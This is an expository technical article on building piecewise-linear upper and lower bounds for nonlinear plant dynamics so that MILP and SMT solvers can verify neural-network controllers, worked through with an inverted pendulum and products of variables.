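# Piecewise-linear enclosures of nonlinear plant dynamics for MILP and SMT verification of learned controllers

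## The closed loop, the safety question and the need for an enclosure

A piecewise-linear enclosure is a pair of functions, each made of connected straight segments, that bound a curved function from below and above over a stated range of inputs. Formal verification, which proves properties of a system instead of sampling its behaviour, uses these enclosures to check physical systems controlled by neural networks. Some solvers can analyse a common kind of neural network exactly, but they accept only linear constraints and choices between linear pieces. The equations of motion of a pendulum or a car contain sines, products and other nonlinear terms. Enclosing these terms lets such a solver handle the network and the physics as one problem, and a proof of safety for that problem also holds for the original equations.

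Later tools build on the version that Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) present in *OVERT*. Their procedure rewrites the equations of motion as a series of simple operations, bounds each nonlinear operation with line segments, and passes the result to an optimisation solver along with the network. *TTT* (2024), a paper on when to run long or short solver queries, starts from the same procedure.

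### The pendulum and its controller

In control theory, the plant is the system being controlled. Here it evolves in discrete time, and a transition function f gives the next state from the current state x and a control input u. The controller is a function c, here a neural network, that maps the current state to the control input. Together, the plant and controller form the closed loop, in which the next state is f(x, c(x)). The starting state therefore determines the whole trajectory.

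The running example is the inverted pendulum of the OVERT paper: a point mass m = 0.5 on a massless rod of length l = 0.5, with gravitational acceleration g = 1 and a motor that applies a torque u at the pivot. Two numbers describe its state, the angle from upright in radians and the angular velocity. The angular acceleration is (g/l) sin(angle) + u/(m l²), which with these values comes to 2 sin(angle) + 8u. Sidrane and colleagues turn this into a discrete rule with Euler's method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step of 0.1 time units:

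next angle = angle + 0.1 velocity

next velocity = velocity + 0.1 (2 sin(angle) + 8u)

For example, the rule maps an angle of 1.1, a velocity of 0.1 and a torque of −0.5 to an angle of 1.11 and a velocity of about −0.12. Without torque, the sine term pushes the pendulum further from upright, so the controller has to apply an opposing torque.

The smaller of the paper's two pendulum controllers has two hidden layers of 25 units and was trained to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller from classical optimal control. Imitation gives no guarantee about how the controller behaves in states that the training examples missed, which is why a proof is useful.

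### The safety question

The initial set is a box: the pendulum can start at any angle between 1 and 1.2 radians (roughly 57 to 69 degrees) with any velocity between 0 and 0.2. A state is unsafe if its angle is below −0.2167 radians, which is about 12.4 degrees past upright on the far side, although the paper's text rounds it to 15. The property therefore limits how far the controller may let the pendulum overshoot.

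The bounded-time safety question is whether any start in the box leads to an unsafe state within T steps, with T = 25 here. The box holds infinitely many starts, so simulation can find a violation but cannot rule one out. Even the million simulated trajectories that Sidrane and colleagues plot for comparison show only part of the system's possible behavior. The reachable set at step t is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at that step after starting in the box. The system is safe up to T exactly when none of the reachable sets up to step T touches the unsafe region.

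The companion question is whether every initial state leads into a goal set within T steps. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) defines this property so that different initial states may reach the goal at different steps. In its car example, the car should come close to the origin within ten steps. Verifiers often check a stronger condition, that the entire reachable set lies inside the goal set at a single step. This condition implies the property, but a system can satisfy the property without meeting the condition.

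Solvers search for a trajectory that starts in the box and violates the property. If they can show that no such trajectory exists, the property holds.

### Why the solvers deal in linear pieces

A ReLU network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a unit active when it passes its input through and inactive when it returns zero. For any fixed choice of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with up to one piece per choice. The smaller pendulum controller has 50 units, which allow up to 2⁵⁰ choices, about 10¹⁵, in a single evaluation.

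A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has a linear objective and linear constraints, and some of its variables are restricted to integers, here 0 or 1. A 0/1 variable can indicate whether a ReLU is active, so linear constraints can describe the network exactly. A typical solver first lets the 0/1 variables take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. It then fixes these variables one after another and discards every branch whose linear program rules out a better solution than the best found so far. For the pendulum, the solver can minimise the angle at step 25. If the minimum is above −0.2167, no trajectory is unsafe at that step.

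A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether some assignment of values satisfies a logical combination of arithmetic constraints, without optimizing an objective. It returns SAT with an example, or UNSAT. For a ReLU with input z, the constraint is that either z ≥ 0 and the output is z, or z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. One component of the solver picks a side of each either/or choice, and another, usually the simplex algorithm for linear constraints, tests whether the picks are compatible. Katz and colleagues point out that a naive search of this kind can split a network with n ReLUs into 2ⁿ subproblems. Their solver, Reluplex, postpones the splits and often avoids them, but verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the worst cases remain hard.

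Both kinds of solver thus split the problem into cases and solve each case with a fast method for linear constraints. Splitting into more cases does not make a curved constraint linear. For example, *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve types of nonlinear constraint supported by a current network verifier, but the verifier's complete SMT procedure covers only the eight piecewise-linear ones, such as ReLU, maximum and absolute value. The verifier handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid only approximately, and the sine is not on the list.

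Some solvers accept sines directly, but the one Sidrane and colleagues tried, dReal, was much slower than their own method on two benchmarks. On the pendulum, dReal hit their 12-hour limit, while their method proved the property in 77 seconds. On a cart with a rotating weight, dReal took about three and a half hours and their method took 79 seconds.

### Enclosing the sine

Most of the pendulum already has the right form. The angle update is linear, the controller is piecewise linear, and the torque enters the velocity update with a constant factor. Giving the sine a variable of its own isolates the difficulty:

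next velocity = velocity + 0.2s + 0.8u, with s = sin(angle)

Only the equation s = sin(angle) does not fit.

An enclosure of a function f on a domain D is a pair of piecewise-linear functions L and U such that L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in D. The largest distance between either bound and f on D is the gap. On the initial range of angles, from 1 to 1.2, one segment on each side is enough for a close fit:

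L(angle) = 0.8414 + 0.4528 (angle − 1)

U(angle) = 0.8913 + 0.4536 (angle − 1.1)

The lower line follows the chord between the ends of the curve, and the upper line follows a tangent at the middle, both with a little slack for rounding. The gap between the lines is below 0.005. The sine is multiplied by 0.2 in the velocity update, so the enclosure shifts the next velocity by less than 0.001 in either direction. The solver receives L(angle) ≤ s ≤ U(angle) in place of s = sin(angle).

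The definition of an enclosure includes the domain on which its bounds hold. After one step the angle can be as large as 1.22, where the lower line L gives 0.941 and the sine is 0.939, so L is no longer a lower bound. The enclosure that was correct for the first step is wrong for the second, and each step needs bounds that hold for every state the system could have reached by then.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses the same definition, extended to functions of several variables. Its verifier, CLIPPER, keeps the enclosures but replaces the MILP solver with a search on graphics processors, because MILP encodings do not scale to large networks.

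### Why a proof carries over

The true problem requires s = sin(angle) at every step, while the relaxed problem requires only L(angle) ≤ s ≤ U(angle). The claim is that every true trajectory also satisfies the relaxed constraints.

Any true trajectory starts in the initial set and obeys the controller and the linear updates, which are the same in both problems. At each step its s equals sin(angle), which lies between L and U as long as the angle lies in that step's domain. The first step's domain contains the initial range of angles, so the condition holds there. Each later domain is chosen to contain all the angles that the relaxed constraints allow up to that point. The true trajectory has satisfied those constraints so far, so its next angle is in the domain too, and the argument repeats up to step T.

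If the solver proves that no relaxed trajectory is unsafe, then no true trajectory is unsafe, because every true trajectory is also a relaxed one. This holds for any valid enclosure, however loose, although a loose one may make the proof fail even when the system is safe.

The converse does not hold, since the relaxed problem also admits trajectories on which s differs from the sine. Suppose the pendulum starts at exactly angle 1.1 and velocity 0 with torque −0.2, and any velocity below 0.018 counts as unsafe. The true next velocity is 0.0182, which is safe. The enclosure allows s to be as low as 0.8867, which gives a next velocity of 0.0173, so the solver reports a violation that the pendulum cannot produce. Such a violation is called a spurious counterexample. A reported violation is therefore confirmed only if it also occurs when replayed on the true equations.

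The same inclusion can prove either that the system reaches its goal or that it does not. If the enlarged reachable set lies inside the goal, so does the true one, and if the enlarged sets miss the goal at every step, the true system never reaches it. A partial overlap proves neither. Sidrane and colleagues found that the enlarged sets for the largest of their car controllers missed the goal at every step, which proved that the car does not reach its goal in ten steps.

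### Approximation without an error bound

A chain of segments that is only close to the sine does not support such an argument. Sidrane and colleagues raise this objection to earlier papers that, they say, either assume piecewise-linear dynamics or replace the true dynamics with a data-driven model that is neither an over- nor an underapproximation.

Assuming a piecewise-linear plant is harmless where the plant really has that form. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) considers only such plants, which makes its results less general but not unsound. The objection does apply to *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018), by Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues. They also verify a pendulum, with different constants, and make it piecewise linear by training ReLU networks to imitate the sine and cosine. They show that their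 MILP encoding answers the reachability question exactly for the system that contains the trained networks. They relate this system to the real pendulum through a definition that accepts any error measure, such as the average difference over a representative sample.

Even when the average error over samples is small, the error between them can be large. A network trained to approximate the sine could match it at every sampled angle and still be off by 0.1 in a narrow band between samples, and a dangerous trajectory through that band would be missing from the model. The paper cites the universal approximation theorem, but the theorem guarantees only that some network comes as close as desired, not that the trained network does. Akintunde and colleagues do acknowledge that the effect of the approximation increases with the number of steps.

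One of their results gives an idea of the size of the error. Their tool reports a violation that starts at angle −0.049 and velocity −0.165 with torque −0.018, and ends at velocity −0.200, right at the threshold of −0.20. Their own equation of motion gives −0.204 for the same inputs. Here the violation survives. But a model that understates speed by 0.004 in one step could just as well report "no violation" where the real pendulum crosses the line. (The figures deserve some caution, since the reported starting angle lies outside the range that the paper gives for this experiment.)

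The trained approximation of the sine has no proven worst-case error. With a proof that it stays within ε of the sine on the whole domain, adding and subtracting ε would give an enclosure. Even without that proof, the approximation is useful for finding bugs, and it exposed a controller that behaved worse on one side of upright than on the other.

### Scope

The guarantee applies to the discrete rule. A real pendulum also moves between steps, and Euler's method introduces an error that the enclosure of the sine does not cover. Sidrane and colleagues regard a continuous system and its discretised version as fundamentally different problems, so they do not compare their tool with continuous-time tools.

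We must also know the rule. If the true mass is 0.55 rather than the assumed 0.5, the factor on the torque is about 7.3 instead of 8, and the proof applies to a different pendulum. The formal model in *Polyhedral Enclosures* allows for some mismatch by letting an unknown disturbance from a fixed set enter at every step. The proof then covers only disturbances in that set.

The horizon is finite, so a proof for 25 steps covers 2.5 time units and does not extend to step 26. A fully general method cannot avoid some limit of this kind. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva et al., 2020) showed that when the number of steps has no bound, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a closed loop eventually reaches a given condition. The proof uses only piecewise-linear functions to build a loop that simulates a Turing machine, storing the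 tape in the digits of real-valued state variables. With a fixed number of steps, the piecewise-linear problem is decidable but NP-complete.

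## Bounding a one-variable function with line segments

One line on each side of the sine was enough for the pendulum's first step, because the angle stayed between 1 and 1.2. Later steps involve wider ranges of angles, which need several segments to keep the gap small. If the pendulum swings through upright, the range also includes angle 0, where the sine changes from curving upward to curving downward. The construction in OVERT handles both problems by splitting the domain where the curvature changes direction, bounding each part with secants on one side and tangents on the other, and joining the parts.

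### Splitting the domain

A function is convex where its second derivative is positive or zero and concave where it is negative or zero. A secant is a straight line through two points on the graph. On a convex region, a secant lies on or above the graph between its two points, and a tangent lies on or below the graph throughout the region. On a concave region, both relations reverse.

On a convex region, secants form the upper bound and tangents the lower, and the reverse holds on a concave region. The second derivative of sin(x) is −sin(x), so between −π/2 and π/2 the sine is convex for negative angles and concave for positive ones, and the interval is split at 0.

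The enclosure's soundness depends on this split. If a tool treated the sine as convex between 0 and 0.5, the secant it used as an upper bound would lie below the curve. Sidrane and colleagues therefore use a fixed list of functions whose convex and concave intervals their program can compute: sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm, hyperbolic tangent, c/x, and powers with a constant base or a constant exponent. For other functions, they suggest either differentiating symbolically and locating the second derivative's sign changes with a certified root-finding method, or checking the finished bounds independently.

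### Secants

Take a convex region from a to b, with breakpoints a = x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ = b. The upper bound is the chain of secants through neighbouring points of the graph. For a fixed number of segments, Sidrane and colleagues look for the breakpoints that minimise the area between the chain and the function. The area under the function does not depend on the breakpoints, so they can minimise the area under the chain instead. That area is a sum of trapezoids:

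½ (f(xᵢ₋₁) + f(xᵢ)) (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to n

Each interior breakpoint xᵢ appears in only two of these terms. Setting the derivative with respect to xᵢ to zero gives

f'(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

In words, the slope of the function at a breakpoint equals the slope of the secant through the two neighbouring breakpoints. This is because adding a breakpoint between two fixed neighbours cuts a triangle off the area under the chain. The triangle is largest when the new point on the curve is farthest from the line joining the neighbours, which is where the curve is parallel to that line.

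A derivative of zero does not guarantee a minimum. Sidrane and colleagues say that the condition appeared to give one in their experiments, but that they have not proved it does. With a single breakpoint x₁, the condition does give a minimum if f'' is positive, because the second derivative of the area is ½ f''(x₁)(b − a), which is then also positive.

With more breakpoints, it is still easy to prove that the best placement for a strictly convex function satisfies the condition. The area depends continuously on the breakpoints, so some placement minimizes it, and no two breakpoints coincide there because moving a duplicate into the middle of a segment would reduce the area. This proves only half of the claim, since the equations might have other solutions, and a numerical solver could return one of those.

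Pokutnyi, Salimov and Stefanchuk (2026), in *Extremal problem of area approximation*, derive the same condition for powers of x and rule out other solutions in some cases. For a quadratic, equal spacing is the unique optimum for any number of breakpoints. For x³ on the interval from 0 to b, the best two interior breakpoints are at about 0.422b and 0.730b, and the area is about 10.5% smaller than with equal spacing. (The cubic proof relies on the area becoming infinite as breakpoints merge, which it does not. But the equations have only one solution in the permitted range, so the argument in the previous paragraph gives the same result.)

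### Tangents

On a concave region, tangents form the upper bound. Suppose one tangent has to cover the segment from p to q, whose midpoint is m. The best choice is the tangent at m:

1. The area under a straight line over the segment is its height at m times the length q − p.
2. A tangent to a concave function never passes below the function, so its height at m is at least f(m).
3. The tangent at m has height exactly f(m), so no other tangent leaves less area.

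If the function is strictly concave, every other tangent lies strictly above the graph at m, so the midpoint tangent is the only optimum. The argument also applies to upper bounds that are not tangents, since any line that bounds the function from above is at least f(m) at m.

Sidrane and colleagues place the breakpoints by again setting the derivative of the total area to zero. The resulting condition is that the tangents on either side of a breakpoint have the same height there, so the least-area chain is continuous without any further requirement. They again observed a unique minimum but describe the proof for arbitrary concave functions as open.

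### Joining the regions

A chain of secants meets the function at both ends of its region, but a chain of midpoint tangents lies above or below the function there, so the bound would jump at an inflection point, where a secant chain meets a tangent chain. OVERT writes each bound as a single formula of maximum and minimum operations, which requires the bound to be continuous. Sidrane and colleagues remove the jump by making the first and last tangents touch the function at the ends of the region instead of at the midpoints of their segments.

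(Anyone implementing this from the paper should note that the printed condition for the last interior breakpoint contains an index error. It uses the midpoint of the final segment, where it should use the midpoint of the segment before.)

### Two segments for the sine

The sine is concave from 0 to π/2, so its lower bound consists of secants. With two segments, the condition for the breakpoint is cos(x₁) = (1 − 0)/(π/2 − 0) ≈ 0.637. This gives x₁ ≈ 0.881, where the sine is 0.771. The lower bound passes through

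(0, 0), (0.881, 0.771) and (1.571, 1)

On each segment, the gap is largest where the slope of the sine, cos(x), equals the slope of the segment. The first segment has slope 0.876 and its largest gap is 0.042, near x = 0.504. The second has slope 0.332 and its largest gap is 0.055, near x = 1.233.

The upper bound consists of two tangents, and both have to touch the curve at an end of the region. The tangent at 0 is y = x and the tangent at π/2 is y = 1. They cross at x = 1, so the upper bound passes through

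(0, 0), (1, 1) and (1.571, 1)

The upper bound's largest gap is 1 − sin(1) ≈ 0.1585, at the breakpoint, which is almost three times the lower bound's largest gap. The pendulum's velocity update multiplies the sine by 0.2, so the upper bound can overestimate the next velocity by up to 0.032, and the lower bound can underestimate it by at most 0.011.

Requiring the bound to meet the curve at both 0 and π/2 causes most of this difference. Without this requirement, two midpoint tangents meet at x ≈ 0.880 and have a largest gap of 0.058. Only the condition at 0 is useful, because the bound joins another piece at that inflection point, whereas π/2 is just the edge of the domain. Keeping only the condition at 0 gives a largest gap of 0.079. Keeping both conditions and adding a third segment reduces the gap to 0.046.

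The sine is symmetric about the origin, so rotating the bounds for positive angles by 180° about the origin gives the bounds for negative angles. From −π/2 to π/2, the upper bound passes through (−1.571, −1), (−0.881, −0.771), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1.571, 1). Sidrane and colleagues report the same bounds for their pendulum, but move each one outward by 0.01 to allow for rounding errors.

### Misplaced breakpoints

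Numerical solvers return approximate and sometimes poor breakpoints, which make the enclosure looser but not invalid. If the breakpoint of the lower bound were at 0.6 instead of 0.881, the largest gap would grow from 0.055 to 0.102, but both segments would still lie below the function because they would be secants of a concave function.

If a breakpoint is misplaced, neighbouring tangent segments no longer meet. Each tangent is still a valid bound on its own interval, so only continuity is lost. OVERT restores continuity by using the larger of the two heights at the breakpoint for an upper bound and the smaller for a lower bound. This can only move a segment away from the function, so the bound remains valid.

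### How large the gap can be

Let s be the secant of f over a segment of length h from a to b, and let M be the largest absolute value of f'' on that segment. Then f and s differ by at most M h²/8 on the segment. This bounds the largest gap without solving for the point where it occurs.

The bound follows from comparing the error e = f − s with the parabola p(x) = ½ M (x − a)(b − x). Both are zero at a and b. The second derivative of p − e is −M − f'', which is never positive, so p − e is concave. A concave function that is zero at both ends of an interval cannot be negative in between, so e ≤ p. The same argument applied to −e gives −e ≤ p. The parabola's maximum, at the midpoint, is ½ M (h/2)² = M h²/8.

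Midpoint tangents satisfy the same bound. By Taylor's theorem, a tangent differs from the function by at most ½ M d² at distance d from the point of contact. Here d is at most h/2, so the bound is ⅛ M h². For a tangent that touches at one end of its segment, d can be as large as h, and the bound is ½ M h², four times as large. An end tangent can therefore cover only half the length for the same accuracy. On a parabola, n segments with the end conditions are exactly as accurate as n − 1 without them.

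On the pendulum's initial range from 1 to 1.2, M is sin(1.2) ≈ 0.932 and h is 0.2, so the bound is 0.0047. The secant's actual error is 0.0045. For the two-segment lower bound above, the formula gives 0.075 and 0.060, and the actual gaps are 0.042 and 0.055. The formula is less accurate on the first segment because the curvature there rises from zero to 0.771, and M is the largest value.

Since h appears squared, halving the length of every segment divides the bound by four. *Relaxation via Separable Estimators* (2026) proves that this quadratic rate still holds when a convex function is applied to a piecewise-linear one and the result is again bounded by tangents and secants.

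### Placing breakpoints for a stated tolerance

OVERT starts from a given number of segments and makes the area small. A user may prefer to set a tolerance τ for the gap and let the program find the breakpoints. The simplest way is to take M over the whole domain in the bound just derived, so that any segment of length at most √(8τ/M) keeps the gap within τ. But equal segments of this length are more than the tolerance requires where the function is nearly straight.

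*Error Bounds for Compositions of Piecewise Affine Approximations* (Glunt, Siefert et al., 2024) compares two methods that adapt the segment length. Both build secants from left to right. The first finds each breakpoint by bisection. It tries an end point, computes the largest error of the secant up to there, and moves the end point left or right until the segment is as long as the tolerance allows. Computing this error generally requires solving a nonlinear optimisation problem, but if the function is known to be convex or concave on the interval, it only requires finding the point where the function's slope equals the secant's.

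The second method replaces the search with algebra. At the current breakpoint, let d₂ be the absolute value of the second derivative, and let d₃ be a bound on the third derivative over the whole domain. Over the next segment, the second derivative can grow to at most d₂ + d₃h. Inserting this for M in M h²/8 gives the condition

(d₃h³ + d₂h²)/8 = τ

and the largest admissible solution h is the length of the next segment. The method needs a function with a continuous third derivative.

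With a tolerance of 0.05, bounding sin(x) from 0 to π/2 takes two segments with bisection and three with the algebraic rule (d₃ = 1). Bisection places its first breakpoint at about 0.938, and the secant from there to π/2 has an error of 0.047. The algebraic rule places breakpoints at 0.737 and 1.305. Glunt and colleagues tested both methods on sin(x), x², x³ and 1/x over a range of tolerances. Bisection again produced fewer breakpoints, but it took significantly longer to compute. The breakpoints are computed once per function and domain, whereas the solver has to handle every extra segment in every later query, so bisection is preferable unless the bounds have to be rebuilt very often.

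Bisection is also common in the verification of neural networks with smooth activation functions. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) describes a variant that doubles the length of a trial segment until the error exceeds the tolerance, then solves for the exact end point. The solver uses ordinary numerical routines without guarantees, but the method then widens the result until it is a proven bound, so placement errors affect only tightness, as with OVERT's secants.

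### Least area or smallest gap

The least-area lower bound for the sine has a largest gap of 0.055, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.05 that bisection meets with the same number of segments. Minimising the area and minimising the largest gap lead to different breakpoints. To minimise the largest gap, the breakpoints must make the errors on all segments equal. If two neighbouring segments had different errors, moving the breakpoint between them to shorten the worse segment would reduce its error. *On the Algebraic Complexity of Optimal Polynomial Approximation Constants* (2026) states this rule for approximation by polynomials of any fixed degree, and the same reasoning applies to secants on a convex or concave region.

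For the sine, the errors are equal when the breakpoint is at about 0.929. The largest gap is then just under 0.049, and the area is only about 1.5% larger than the minimum. Raising the whole chain by 0.049 turns this lower bound into an upper bound, because the sine is never more than 0.049 above the original chain.

The table compares all of these two-segment bounds on the interval from 0 to π/2.

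| Bound | Breakpoint | Largest gap | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, secants with least area | 0.881 | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| Lower, secants with equal errors | 0.929 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Upper, tangents at 0 and π/2 (OVERT) | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.071 |
| Upper, tangent at 0 and a midpoint tangent | 0.758 | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| Upper, two midpoint tangents | 0.880 | 0.058 | 0.025 |
| Upper, equal-error secants raised by 0.049 | 0.929 | 0.049 | 0.027 |

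For verification, the largest gap seems more relevant than the area. The area averages the gap over the domain, but a solver searching for an unsafe trajectory can choose the angle where the gap is widest. The choice of criterion matters little on the secant side in this example, and on the tangent side it matters far less than the end conditions.

### Using as few segments as possible

Each additional segment adds constraints and usually 0/1 variables to a MILP. Researchers in global optimisation, who also replace curved functions with segments, have therefore looked for chains that meet a given tolerance with the fewest segments.

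Rebennack and Kallrath (2014), in *Continuous Piecewise Linear Delta-Approximations for Univariate Functions*, allow the breakpoints to lie off the curve. They look for a continuous chain of line segments that stays within δ of the function and has as few breakpoints as possible. Shifting the chain down or up by δ gives a lower or upper bound, each with a gap of at most 2δ. They prove that neither bound could achieve this gap with fewer breakpoints. The chain can pass through inflection points, so the method doesn't need to split the function into regions or impose end conditions.

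The chain is hard to compute because the condition has to hold at every point of the domain. The method imposes the condition on a finite grid, solves the resulting problem, searches between grid points for the largest violation, and refines the grid if it finds a violation. For arbitrary continuous functions, even checking whether a given chain stays within δ is NP-hard. On the sine from 0 to 2π with δ = 0.005, a heuristic version found a chain with 18 breakpoints in under a second, but computing the tightest possible chain with 18 breakpoints took about three hours.

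Making every segment as long as possible, as bisection does, is a shortcut that can use more segments than necessary. Rebennack and Kallrath give an example in which it produces three segments although two would do. Each segment in a continuous chain has to start where the last one ended, so stretching one to its limit can leave the next with a bad starting point.

This problem disappears if the chain may jump between segments. Codsi, Ngueveu and Gendron (2025) prove in *LinA* that choosing the longest possible segment each time is optimal in that case. Given any optimal solution, replacing its first segment with the longest possible one shortens or removes the segments that follow and never adds any. The same argument then applies to the rest of the domain.

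They also give an exact description of the longest segments for convex functions. For an upper bound with tolerance δ, a longest segment is a secant whose largest gap from the curve is δ, unless it reaches the end of the domain first. The bisection method of Glunt and colleagues finds these segments, which meet on the curve. On a convex region, bisection therefore gives an upper bound with the fewest possible segments, even among discontinuous bounds. For a lower bound, a longest segment is a tangent with a gap of δ at both ends, and these segments also meet, at a distance δ below the curve. A continuous bound needs more segments than a discontinuous one only where regions of different curvature meet.

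LinA computes such bounds in milliseconds. The review of the field in *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions* (Duguet, Ngueveu and Lamothe, 2026) reports that LinA solves all the standard one-variable test problems in negligible time.

Continuous chains have become much faster to compute too. Warwicker and Rebennack (2024), in *Efficient continuous piecewise linear regression for linearising univariate non-linear functions*, keep the refinement loop of the 2014 paper but replace the slow optimisation in each round with an algorithm whose running time grows linearly with the number of grid points. It was at least 11 times as fast as five earlier methods on their test functions, and in one case more than 328,000 times as fast. If the function is convex, the chain is convex too.

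Warwicker and Rebennack (2026) have since published ready-made breakpoints for six common functions in *Optimal Piecewise Linear Approximations for Sigmoid, Tanh, Probability Density and Cumulative Distribution*. For the hyperbolic tangent between −4 and 4, the error is 0.0228 with six optimal breakpoints and 0.102 with six equally spaced ones. With ten breakpoints, the errors are 0.0075 and 0.0673. These chains run on both sides of the curve, so the gap of an upper or lower bound made from them is up to twice as large. Equal spacing is also a weaker baseline than OVERT's least-area placement.

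Secants of a convex function are valid bounds by construction, but the validity of these optimised chains depends on the computed value of δ, which comes from a numerical search for the largest error. Rebennack and Kallrath, for example, accept violations of up to 10⁻⁵. A verifier that uses such a chain must add a margin for such violations or prove the bound separately.

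## Bounding products and functions of several variables

The pendulum's update rule contains a single nonlinear function of one variable, so one-variable bounds are enough. Other plants have update rules that multiply variables together. The car in the OVERT paper, for example, has two position coordinates, a heading θ and a speed v, and its first coordinate changes by 0.2 v cos(θ) in each step. Even the pendulum's rule contains a product if it is more accurate than Euler's. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) uses a second-order rule for a pendulum with other constants, and the velocity update contains the velocity times the cosine of the angle. With the constants of the running example, this extra term would be 0.01 velocity cos(angle).

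OVERT breaks formulas in several variables into sums and one-variable functions. OvertPoly, which Akinwande and colleagues present in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, instead stores upper and lower values on a grid over all the formula's variables.

### Rewriting with auxiliary variables

Sidrane and colleagues demonstrate the rewriting on sin(x² + y − log z), where x, y and z each lie between 1 and 2. The program starts at the outermost operation, the sine, and replaces its argument with a new variable. It then breaks down the argument in the same way, until every new variable equals either a function of one variable or a sum or difference. It does not split linear expressions.

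Each enclosure needs a domain, so each new variable needs an interval. Interval arithmetic computes these intervals from the innermost terms of the formula outwards, by combining the endpoints of intervals already known.

| New variable | Definition | Interval | Constraint in the relaxed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x² | 1 to 4 | lower and upper bound |
| b | a + y | 2 to 6 | the equation itself |
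| c | log z | 0 to 0.693 | lower and upper bound |
| d | b − c | 1.307 to 6 | the equation itself |
| s | sin d | −1 to 1 | lower and upper bound |

For example, d is smallest when b is 2 and c is 0.693. The interval for d contains π, where the sine changes from concave to convex, so the sine's bounds have two joined parts.

The gaps between the functions and their bounds add up. If one secant bounds x² from above and another bounds log z from below, d can be too large by up to 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. The sine's slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so this contributes at most 0.31 to the error in s, in addition to the gap from bounding the sine itself.

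The intervals in the table are exact because x, y and z each appear only once. When a variable appears twice, interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as independent. For x² − x with x in [1, 2], it computes [1, 4] − [1, 2] = [−1, 3], although the true range is [0, 2]. The wider interval is still valid, but the next function then needs an enclosure on a domain twice as long. Two small linear programs can remove this excess width. With x² bounded below by its tangents at 1 and 2 and above by its secant, minimising and maximising x² − x gives exactly [0, 2].

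### Products as sums of logarithms

Sums and one-variable functions do not directly cover the product of two variables. OVERT converts products and quotients with two identities that hold for positive x and y:

xy = exp(log x + log y)

x/y = exp(log x − log y)

The car's initial heading is between 2.1 and 2.11 radians, where the cosine is negative, so the identity does not apply as it stands. Sidrane and colleagues therefore rescale both variables so that the argument of each logarithm runs from ξ to 1 + ξ, where ξ is a small positive constant. Let a and b be the widths of the ranges of x and y. The rescaling writes x = α + ap and y = β + bq, where α and β are constants and p and q are the rescaled variables. Multiplying out gives

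xy = αβ + αbq + βap + ab pq

Only the last term is nonlinear, and p and q are positive, so the identity applies to pq. Any error in pq is multiplied by ab, which is small when the ranges are narrow.

Each product now requires enclosures for two logarithms and an exponential. The logarithms are awkward to enclose because they are steep near ξ. With ξ = 0.1, log p rises from −2.30 to 0.10, mostly at the lower end of p's range.

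### Products as differences of squares

A second identity works for either sign and needs only two curved functions, both of them squares:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

Siefert and colleagues use this form for products. They treat x/y as x times 1/y, which takes three curved functions, and x^y as exp(y log x), which takes four. (Their printed steps for x^y use x in two places where they should use y, so they compute x^x.)

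An upper bound on xy combines an upper bound on (x + y)² with a lower bound on (x − y)². Suppose a secant provides the first and a midpoint tangent the second. Let s and t be the distances of x and y from the middle of their ranges, counted as negative below the middle. The secant is too high by (a + b)²/4 − (s + t)², and the tangent is too low by (s − t)². Adding these and dividing by 4 gives an error of

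(a + b)²/16 − st

This is largest when x and y are at opposite ends of their ranges, where −st = ab/4. The largest gap is therefore (a + b)²/16 + ab/4, and the lower bound on xy has the same gap.

Variants of the identity save work when a system contains many products of the same variables. Beach, Burlacu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches for Non-Convex Mixed-Integer Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming*, combine two of them:

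xy ≤ ½(x² + y² − (x − y)²)

xy ≥ ½((x + y)² − x² − y²)

Both are equalities, but if each is used in only one direction, the squares of the sum and the difference need only lower bounds. A lower bound on a convex function is a list of tangents that all hold at once, so the solver never has to choose between them. It has to choose between segments only for the upper bounds on x² and y², and every product that contains x can share the bounds on x². With six variables and all their pairwise products, the solver has to choose segments for 6 squares. Using either equality alone in both directions would require this for 21 squares, one for each variable and one for each pair. Using each in one direction also halves the error bound.

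### McCormick envelopes

The McCormick envelope bounds a product directly, without any curved functions. Let x lie between x₁ and x₂ and y between y₁ and y₂, and write z for xy. The envelope consists of four linear inequalities:

z ≥ x₁y + y₁x − x₁y₁

z ≥ x₂y + y₂x − x₂y₂

z ≤ x₂y + y₁x − x₂y₁

z ≤ x₁y + y₂x − x₁y₂

The first follows from multiplying out (x − x₁)(y − y₁) ≥ 0, which holds because neither factor is negative. The second follows in the same way from (x₂ − x)(y₂ − y) ≥ 0, the third from (x₂ − x)(y − y₁) ≥ 0 and the fourth from (x − x₁)(y₂ − y) ≥ 0.

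The derivation also gives the size of the gap. The true product exceeds the first lower bound by (x − x₁)(y − y₁) and the second by (x₂ − x)(y₂ − y). Let x be a fraction s of the way along its range and y a fraction t along its own. With widths a and b, the two distances are

ab st and ab (1 − s)(1 − t)

The gap is the smaller of the two, so it is at most the square root of their product, ab √(s(1 − s)) √(t(1 − t)). Each of these two roots is at most ½, so the gap is at most ab/4, which it reaches at the centre of the box. The same argument applies to the upper bounds.

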